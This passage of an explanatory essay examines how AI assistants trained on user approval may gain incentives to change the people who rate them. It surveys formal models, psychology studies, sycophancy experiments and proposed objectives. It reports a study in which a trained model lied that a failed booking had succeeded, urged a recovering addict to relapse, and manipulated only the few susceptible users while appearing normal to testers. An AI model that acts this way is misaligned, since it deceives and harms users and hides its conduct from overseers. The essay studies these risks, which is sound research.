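| Ordinary mood | 5 | 0 |
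| Generous mood | 25 | 20 |

In either mood, she would rather the assistant left her alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points of real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An assistant that maximizes real-time reward would therefore influence her, even though she objects to it in both moods.

Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect her agreement with herself. Someone who believes a good life consists of feeling good might side with the assistant, but that person no longer treats her judgement as the standard and is using her scores to measure how good she feels.

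### How far ahead the assistant looks

Carroll and colleagues count an assistant as influencing a person if her cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the assistant had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences her in this sense. This includes influence that is only a side effect of the best policy, so the assistant need not be trying to change her. Whether influencing her helps the assistant meet its objective often depends on the time horizon.

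Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward creates such an incentive. It covers a finite DR-MDP in which the result of each action is certain and a person can be in one of two cognitive states. She starts in one, a particular action moves her to the other, and she can't go back. If her long-run average score per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

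The reason is that the system loses points once by changing her but gains them at every later step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops, but his numbers illustrate the effect. Compared with doing nothing, converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. A stronger objection would delay the incentive to convert him but not remove it. If the natural Bob objected by 10,000 points instead of 100, the gains would make up for the loss after 112 further steps, which is less than four months at one step a day.

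The theorem is about best policies, which a real system may never find. It also doesn't establish how often an assistant could move people into a higher-scoring state, but that condition seems easy to meet. Someone who has stopped worrying about her health is likely to be more satisfied on an average evening than someone who still worries, at least until she gets ill.

Shortening the horizon prevents some of this, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps if it is trained to optimize over only five. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people disillusioned with later recommendations, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may make it worthwhile to build up an addictive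 habit, which takes more time. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is the best strategy at every odd horizon and at no even one.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a developer keeps retraining such a system on the sessions it produces, and its predictions become accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. They add that real recommender systems are messier. Their examples show that influence incentives are possible, but finding out whether assistants actually change their users requires a different kind of evidence.

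### Idealising someone who has already changed

In the formula, θ\* stays the same whatever the assistant does to Alice, but a developer has to work out what θ\* is, usually starting from the actual Alice. The assistant's effect on her can therefore change the reflective verdict the developer reaches.

Suppose the assistant has soothed her for a year before anyone works out her reflective verdict. In the idealisation she is calm, as she already was, and she learns what burgers do to someone with her condition, but she accepts it. Yudkowsky's version would also make her more like the person she wishes she were. She once wished to be someone whom cravings didn't control, but she no longer does. She can therefore still approve of the soothing after her mistakes about burgers are corrected, because the idealisation starts from the desires that the soothing left her with.

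One reply is that a fully informed Alice would also know that the assistant had soothed her because this raised her ratings, and she might well disown the result. This is a good reason to include the history of her desires among the facts, but it may not be enough. The coached Alice could learn just as much about how the assistant gave her a taste for vegetables and be grateful, and the soothed Alice might be grateful too.

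The assistant may also supply the information Alice receives before she reflects. It then decides which facts she hears and in what order, and the order alone may change her verdict. If a model of Alice is used in her place, that model may be based mostly on her conversations with the assistant. Its predictions could then accurately match what she would say and still reflect what the assistant had taught her to think.

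### "As judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists faced a version of this problem before AI assistants were common. A nudge, such as automatic enrolment in a pension scheme, is a way of presenting options that steers people towards one but leaves them free to choose another. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein later divided the cases into three categories in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017).

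Often, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. For example, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS, which guides people where they have already decided to go.

A second category covers problems of self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but has been unable to quit. When his government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, and he quits. This satisfies the criterion if he welcomes the pictures both before and after they work. The economist Robert Sugden had suggested that few people would admit to such problems. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, and 70% said they did. The survey was small and informal, and he began the question by telling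 people that many others believe they have such a problem. But Alice's first instruction shows that she would also have said yes.

Some nudges create or alter the preferences of the people they steer. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employer automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, and she prefers that one. In another example, Thomas is unsure about having an operation. His doctor advises him to have it in one world and not to have it in the other, and he follows the advice both times because the doctor stresses what he would lose by deciding otherwise. Whichever way these people are nudged, they will agree that they are better off.

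A nudge can also overturn a clear preference. Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving, until a set of vivid warnings puts him off so much that he can't imagine why anybody would do it. He now judges himself better off without the calls, though before the warnings he would have judged the opposite.

Sugden objected that the criterion is not much use where people lack stable preferences underneath their mistakes, and that nudging them is then "straightforwardly paternalistic". Sunstein accepts the word, saying that he and Thaler meant the criterion only to limit what a paternalist may do, not to clear them of paternalism. He also agrees that the criterion gives no single answer in the cases of the health plan and the operation, and that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning that someone has to ask directly which option would make the person's life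 go better. Alternatively, he says, one could find out what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively.

Sunstein maintains that the criterion still rules some options out. When an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, Gretchen, who used to enjoy high-calorie meals, starts choosing salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed the criterion. This constrains a cafeteria, which can do little to Gretchen beyond moving the salads. It is a much weaker constraint on an assistant that talks to Alice every day, because if she dislikes its choice, it can keep influencing her until she no longer does. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero finally loves Big Brother, and admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge meets the criterion by altering people's preferences.

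Carroll and colleagues report a stricter test proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He argues that approval after a nudge can mislead if the nudge manipulated the person into different preferences, so people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial. Soothing Alice fails this test because she would have rejected it at the start, while the coaching she asked for passes. The test guards against changes that people would not have wanted, but it can also rule out some that they needed. For example, it may reject the warnings that put Jonathan off his phone if he would have objected to them beforehand.

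### When she would be happy with either life

Some choices lead to experiences that change people so much that the choices are hard to judge even in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes her definitions of two kinds. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

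Paul's best-known case is becoming a parent. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024) explains her argument. A person who chooses rationally multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In a choice like this one, part of the value lies in what it would be like to live that way, which the person has to assess by imagining it. But people can't imagine an experience of a kind they have never had. Parenthood may also change the person's preferences, so they have to decide whether to go by their current preferences or the ones they would acquire, and they probably don't know what those would be.

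Most of the replies Villiger surveys concern the prospective parent's ignorance of what parenthood would feel like. Several philosophers say she can ask people who have children. Others say parenthood resembles familiar experiences enough for her to imagine it roughly, or that she can decide on other grounds. A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

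Better predictions would not remove this circularity. Even a perfect forecast of Alice's feelings might show that she would be equally happy, and equally approving, with or without a child. Like Harman's girl, she would then have to choose on other grounds. Parents' testimony has a similar weakness because parenthood has already changed them.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the criterion indeterminate for life-changing, transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think welfare-based criteria may resolve the matter, but they see serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that the lives resulting from each choice can't be compared on a common scale.

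Paul had earlier suggested a different basis for such decisions, on which Alice should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, however it turns out. She can answer that without knowing how parenthood would change her, and her answer does not rely on the approval of the person she would become. But according to Villiger, the proposal won little support. Critics ask why the value of discovery should decide the matter if an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. The proposal also doesn't help someone who must choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and moving alone to a distant country.

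An assistant that aims for Alice's welfare instead of her approval needs a way to measure welfare. If it asks her every month how satisfied she is with her life, its own advice has shaped her answers too. It could look at evidence that depends less on her opinion, such as her blood pressure or her debts. That evidence might well be enough to choose between soothing her and coaching her, but it is unlikely to settle whether she should have a child.

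## Evidence that assistants change the people who judge them

The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is invented, including its numbers. To find out whether anything like it happens to real people, researchers have to test three claims: that assistants change what people believe or want, that these changes raise people's later approval, and that training rewards assistants for causing them.

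One of these claims can be true without the others. An assistant might persuade Alice to stop worrying about salt without her rating the assistant any higher. Or she might rate it higher because it flatters her, though her views on salt haven't changed. Either effect could also occur with an assistant whose training never rewarded it.

The claims also need different evidence. To show that an assistant changes people, researchers should assign people to assistants at random, because those who seek out flattery may already differ from everyone else. To show that the change raises approval, they must separate its effect from other causes of high ratings. To show that training rewards the change, they must train an assistant on people's approval and see what it learns.

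### What choosing does to the chooser

Psychologists studied how choices change people long before AI assistants existed. In 1956, Jack Brehm had women rate household goods such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let each woman choose one of two items to keep, and then asked for new ratings. The women rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many similar experiments followed, and psychologists generally concluded that choosing something makes people like it more.

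Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same pattern would appear even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman really values a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 5, but her ratings are imprecise and on the first day she gives both 5.5. Offered a choice, she will probably take the toaster. When she rates them again, with different errors, she will on average give 6 and 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 because her choice revealed which item she already preferred, not because her preferences changed. Chen and Risen supported this with an experiment in which some people gave both sets of ratings before choosing. Between the two ratings, the items they later chose still rose relative to the ones they rejected.

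Researchers could easily repeat this mistake when studying an assistant. If people who followed the assistant's advice are happier with the result than people who ignored it, the advice may have changed their tastes, or they may have followed it because it already suited their tastes.

Other experiments avoid the problem Chen and Risen raised. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed meaningless characters, so the choice could not reveal an existing preference. Afterwards, people still raised their rating of the destination they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled experiments that avoid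 the problem and still found the effect.

So choosing seems to change preferences, though usually only modestly. The result with the computer suggests that this effect, like choice-supportive memory, depends on people seeing the choice as their own.

People can also come to prefer something because they wrongly believe they chose it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features found only on the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

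In a later experiment, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), the same group let people choose again after the swap, and people became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found a similar effect on a less trivial matter, politics, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They altered people's survey answers and asked them to explain the altered ones. People's attitudes moved towards the false answers, and some of the shift remained a week later.

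This result is worrying for anyone whose assistant records their preferences. If Alice's assistant wrongly tells her that she decided in March to relax about her diet, she may accept this, give a reason for the decision, and start to agree with it.

### How flattering advice affects judgement

Experiments with AI show that even one conversation can change how people see their own behaviour. Besides the live-chat experiment with 800 people, Cheng and colleagues ran two in which participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the effect of the affirming reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

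| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| The person's own past dispute, in live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had settled views about those disputes. Even so, a full point is a large shift for an eight-round chat. In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't significantly change how far it shifted their judgements. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant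 difference to their judgements either.

In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues compared a model instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable with one instructed to treat them as the opposite, and did not include a neutral version. The one-point difference therefore combines the increase from flattery with the decrease from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as agreement. They also measured people's views straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether anyone still felt in the right a month later.

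Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, in a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding. But it suggests that some of the effect they found may come from the criticism.

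Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those given an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The sycophantic group was still more willing to ask friends and family for personal advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

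People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But people in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues take this to mean that effortless understanding from an AI makes people expect more from human relationships. If so, the assistant has changed the standard by which people judge their friends. However, the study did not randomly assign people to feel more or less understood, so this explanation is less certain than the drop itself.

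A further experiment, with 592 people, suggests how such a change might begin. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). People who feel that way may never hear a friend's less flattering opinion.

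### Five days with a personalised adviser

Alice's assistant would also have a lot of information about her, which might give it more influence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One kept no memory between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile that a language model had written from the person's answers to a long questionnaire.

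As the days went by, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation did not significantly affect how close they felt or how much they regretted their decisions and disclosures. In a final task, personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions, although they may have accepted more of the plausible ones from the chatbot with memory.

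Personalisation seems to have made people less receptive at first. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so Akbulut and colleagues think its instructions on how to personalise may be responsible. The group with questionnaire profiles largely caught up over the following days.

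People's views about AI also changed. By the end, they found it more acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things (up 0.74 points) and to seek friendship or care from one (each up a little under half a point). People might judge an assistant by these standards, which changed within a week. The researchers can't be sure that the chatbots caused the change, because every group talked to one, and five days of thinking about relationships and answering surveys might also have had some effect.

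The same problem affects the most striking result. After the study, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. People whose chatbot had no personal information, or only memories of earlier sessions, had also become less comfortable asking humans. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile of them had not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which draws on a large file of data seems more like a machine, and so is harder to treat as a substitute for a person. That explanation is a guess, but people were randomly assigned to the groups, so the way developers personalise an assistant may matter more than whether they do.

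### Whether the change raises approval

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the flattering model made participants surer that they were in the right. They then rated its replies higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. These participants seem similar to Bob, but people generally like being agreed with, so they might have given the same ratings even if the flattery had not changed their views.

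An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same blunt reply from an unfamiliar assistant. If people who had become surer of themselves after being flattered rated that reply lower than the others did, their changed views would be affecting their approval. Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not include this comparison.

Ratings that rise while an assistant stays the same are more informative. The AI systems in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet people felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. Akbulut and colleagues' participants also rated the chatbot without memory more highly over time. Presumably the users, or how they used the system, had changed.

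Some of the rise in ratings may be deserved, because people may learn with practice to explain their problems better and so get better answers. But they may also have got used to the chatbot and begun to expect less of it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of being understood rose faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, though both groups had the same amount of practice. This suggests that the flattery itself had a growing effect, though a limited one, since the conversations did not make people feel increasingly good or increasingly certain of their views.

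### Signs of change in ordinary conversations

In most experiments, researchers choose the topics, and the study ends before anyone's life has changed much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

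Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead to any of these results. A conversation can have this potential when an assistant agrees that a user's neighbours are conspiring against him, judges whether his partner is a bad person, or writes his break-up message. If Alice asks whether a friend who nags her about food is toxic and the assistant says yes, the conversation has some of this potential even if she doesn't believe the answer.

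Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. An assistant that handles Alice's diet and social life would therefore work mostly in these higher-risk areas.

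Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant.

Users who had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, and some said "It wasn't me". But users who had come to believe in conspiracies mostly kept believing in them, even after ending relationships or losing money as a result. The first group resembles Derek, who disapproved of the life his assistant had led him into, and the second resembles Bob.

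In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those with signs of actions or value judgements that users would disown were rated well below average. If users reward an assistant for misleading them and penalise it only when they notice, their ratings will not identify the cases where they were misled without noticing.

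But the method could produce some of this pattern. The classifier often detected a misguided action because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. It detected a distorted belief from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users. Someone who acted on bad advice and didn't mention it would appear in neither group.

Researchers also can't easily tell from a single transcript whether a conversation changed anyone. A man who tells Claude that his colleagues are spying on him may have believed it for years. In these cases, users most often actively sought confirmation and then built on it, so Claude may have strengthened some beliefs and left others unchanged. To tell which, researchers would need to learn what each person believed beforehand and what similar people came to believe without the conversation. Sharma and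 colleagues could not follow individuals from one conversation to the next.

The classifier also adds some uncertainty. Its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as within one level. Users' ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. Among the conversations they rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say how much of the rise came from new models and how much from changes in who gave feedback or in what people were willing to disclose.

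### Whether training rewards it

None of these studies trained an assistant on the approval of the people it had influenced. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what such training can do. They repeatedly trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users played by another language model. Some users wanted emotional support, and others wanted help with a booking or advice about a risky habit.

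The trained model learned to do whatever earned approval. It told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and it encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs again. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. A developer who tested it with a few ordinary users would probably have noticed nothing. Safety training or using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

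The experiment by Williams and colleagues is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people if some of them reward it. It doesn't show how many real people would, because the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond. Those users also had no lasting preferences for the model to change, so the experiment has little bearing on the claim that assistants change people.

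Later evidence is mixed. In the RLHS experiments, chatbots trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers also learned to mislead them, and OpenAI thinks users' thumbs-ups probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model, a kind of reward model, is more reassuring. The model, which was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it did not simply reflect users' thumbs-ups.

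The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected stayed about the same as the sets grew, so the model had learned neither to avoid such replies nor to favour them, as users' raw ratings seem to do.

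The prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled the replies sometimes labelled very similar ones differently. Picking the best of 32 replies is also much weaker optimisation than full training, which can make a model produce replies it would otherwise almost never give.

This preference model also stayed fixed during the test. A company that keeps collecting ratings, however, gets many of them from people who already use its assistant. If using an assistant changes what people approve of, the next preference model will be trained on their changed views and may reward the assistant for changing those views further. Researchers could look for this by training one preference model on ratings from new users and another on ratings from similar people who had used the assistant for a year, then comparing which replies each model scores highest.

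## Judges that the assistant's choice cannot alter

If an assistant can change the people who rate it, a developer might look for a judge it cannot change. One candidate is Alice as she was before she first used the assistant. Another is Alice as she would be today if she had never used it. Researchers have turned these and several other ideas into formal rules. Each rule removes some of the assistant's influence but has a drawback.

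### Freezing the first preferences

The most direct remedy is to record what Alice wants at the start and score every later step by that record. In the notation of the DR-MDP, where θ_0 is her initial cognitive state, the assistant maximises

initial reward = R(0 | θ_0) + R(1 | θ_0) + … + R(H−1 | θ_0)

Carroll and colleagues think a developer can come close to having a judge the assistant can't alter by learning a reward model from one person's early feedback, then training the assistant against it over long simulated conversations. Making Alice easier to please no longer increases the assistant's reward, because the reward model is based on her feedback from before she changed. If Bob doesn't yet believe in conspiracy theories, the best policy under his reward model is not to influence him.

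The drawback is lock-in, which means holding a person to the preferences they had when the developer recorded them. If someone starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained this way may encourage those patterns, even if the person would soon have begun to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one. If he recovered, the system would convert him again, whatever he now wanted. Asking for his preferences again every year might not free him either, since a believer will again say that he wants conspiracy theories.

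Freezing the preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In Derek's case, which Carroll and colleagues call the "writer's curse", an assistant that serves his initial ambition to be a poet turns him into someone who dislikes being one. It keeps encouraging him because only the earlier Derek's scores count. One could reply that Derek got what he asked for, unhappiness included, which seems a fair defence of the first few months, but it is harder to defend twenty years of poetry for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

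In another of their examples, the assistant changes a man's preferences to satisfy his old ones. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two. The original Charlie scores this outcome at 0, up from −1, but the new Charlie, who is worried and still short of his target, scores it at −5.

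### The preferences she would have had anyway

People's tastes change without any help from an assistant, and a developer can try to allow for that. Carroll and colleagues' "natural shifts" objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the assistant had always done nothing. When several futures were possible, it averages over them:

natural-shifts reward = the sum, over all steps t, of the average of R(t | θ), with θ drawn from P(θ_t | the assistant does nothing)

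If Alice would have grown tired of burgers by the age of forty, the assistant can act on that when she is forty, which it could not do under initial reward. But it gets no credit for changes she would not have made alone, so if she learns to enjoy vegetables only because it coached her, her enjoyment doesn't count. Derek still becomes an unhappy poet under this rule. Without an assistant, he would have gone on dreaming of poetry and writing none, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones.

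Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, approach the problem through cause and effect. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then train the system to maximise only those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part:

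path-specific score of an action = the total reward if the system takes the action but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

They illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river is blocking the shorter route, and the robot can knock them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
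|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary robot barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as though the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Barging then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The example includes no reward for pulling them out. Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the robot adapts to changes in the delicate part with no incentive to cause them.

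For Alice, the delicate part would be how much she cares about her health. When the assistant considers soothing her, it calculates how she would score the coming months if her concern had followed its usual course, so soothing her can't score higher by making her care less. If a good check-up relaxes her, the assistant can still take that into account.

The designer has to specify how the person's preferences would usually develop, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate the person's development under a default policy that the designer trusts. A cruder way is to apply a rule about how such preferences tend to change. The crudest is to hold the preferences fixed, which may be good enough if they change little over the period.

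Even then, the system may change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume what they call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without stability, using a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Recommenders show articles to ten types of user, who become slightly more interested in the topics they see. Every so often, the simulation replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Normally this favours recommenders that make their users more predictable. When Farquhar and colleagues instead chose the best by path-specific scores, users' preferences drifted less, and the recommendations stayed about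 as accurate. Preferences still drifted, since even random recommendations moved them somewhat, and accurate ones moved them more because they kept showing users the same topics.

The test shows that an assistant may change Alice even when it has no incentive to. It can't measure how much real users would change, because the drift follows from an assumption built into the simulation.

### Banning influence, or looking only one step ahead

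A stricter designer could forbid accidental changes too. Under Carroll and colleagues' "constrained" objective, the assistant maximises real-time reward but may use only policies that satisfy

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing)

This constraint requires every course the person's cognitive state might take to be exactly as likely with the assistant as without it. It protects Bob from conversion and leaves Derek with his daydreams, but in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, only doing nothing satisfies it. Because a cognitive state includes beliefs, the rule, read literally, would stop a tutor from teaching and Alice's assistant from telling her about a drug interaction she would not otherwise have discovered.

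Myopic training leaves the assistant free to influence people but removes later rewards. At each step, the assistant maximises only R(t | θ_t), the person's score for that step. It doesn't convert natural Bob, because the gains from converting him come later and don't count. If he is already a believer, however, showing him more conspiracy theories scores well immediately, so the assistant keeps him a believer.

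Influence that is rewarded immediately also remains possible, as with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can work this way too, because a language model can infer what a user would like to hear and tailor a single reply to it. The assistant also loses the ability to plan for slow benefits, so coaching that annoys Alice tonight but helps her in the spring looks simply bad.

### A veto for every self

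The remedies so far either pick one judge or try to keep the judge from changing. ParetoUD, another of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, consults every version of the person that some policy of the assistant could bring about. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state θ. "Pareto" refers to the second half of the rule. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

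In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. The table gives each Bob's total over three steps, depending on how many times the system shows him conspiracy theories.

| Times shown | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | +100 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 |

The influenced Bob would welcome any move down the table. But each showing lowers the natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes even the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, since even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single showing lowers his expected total. The numbers are the same in the example of Diana's personal trainer, so ParetoUD forbids it to nudge her off the couch.

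ParetoUD can permit real help when the selves agree enough. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to argue for either career, and Carroll and colleagues would let the assistant choose between them arbitrarily. They mention that a voting rule might share the gains more fairly among the selves, but some voting rules would require assuming that ten points for the cook are worth the same as ten points for the teacher. Part of ParetoUD's appeal is that it avoids this assumption.

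The rule gives a veto even to possible selves whom the system never has to create. Suppose the system in Bob's example could also show him history documentaries, which leave him in his natural state. The natural Bob scores each documentary +20, and the conspiracy theorist would score each −150. The natural Bob would rather see the documentaries than nothing, but the conspiracy theorist would rather see nothing, so the rule forbids them. The conspiracy theorist has a veto only because the system could turn Bob into him. If the developer removed the system's ability to show conspiracy theories, the rule would allow the documentaries.

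Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test and that ParetoUD would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that if a system has no unambiguously good action to take, its designers may want to reconsider building it.

ParetoUD can also be too permissive. It allows the assistant to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, a result that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie thinks he should drink more than one unit a day, so every version scores the outcome above inaction, even though he ends up more worried and less satisfied than he began. He might well object to being made anxious, but in the model he cannot do so directly, because each version of him can score actions and their results but not the change from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending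 the model to let people score such changes. This would matter for Alice too, since her first instruction was about which of her desires should take priority.

### Learning that the assistant cannot rig

An assistant that is still learning what Alice wants can also influence its judge by steering the learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that guard against this.

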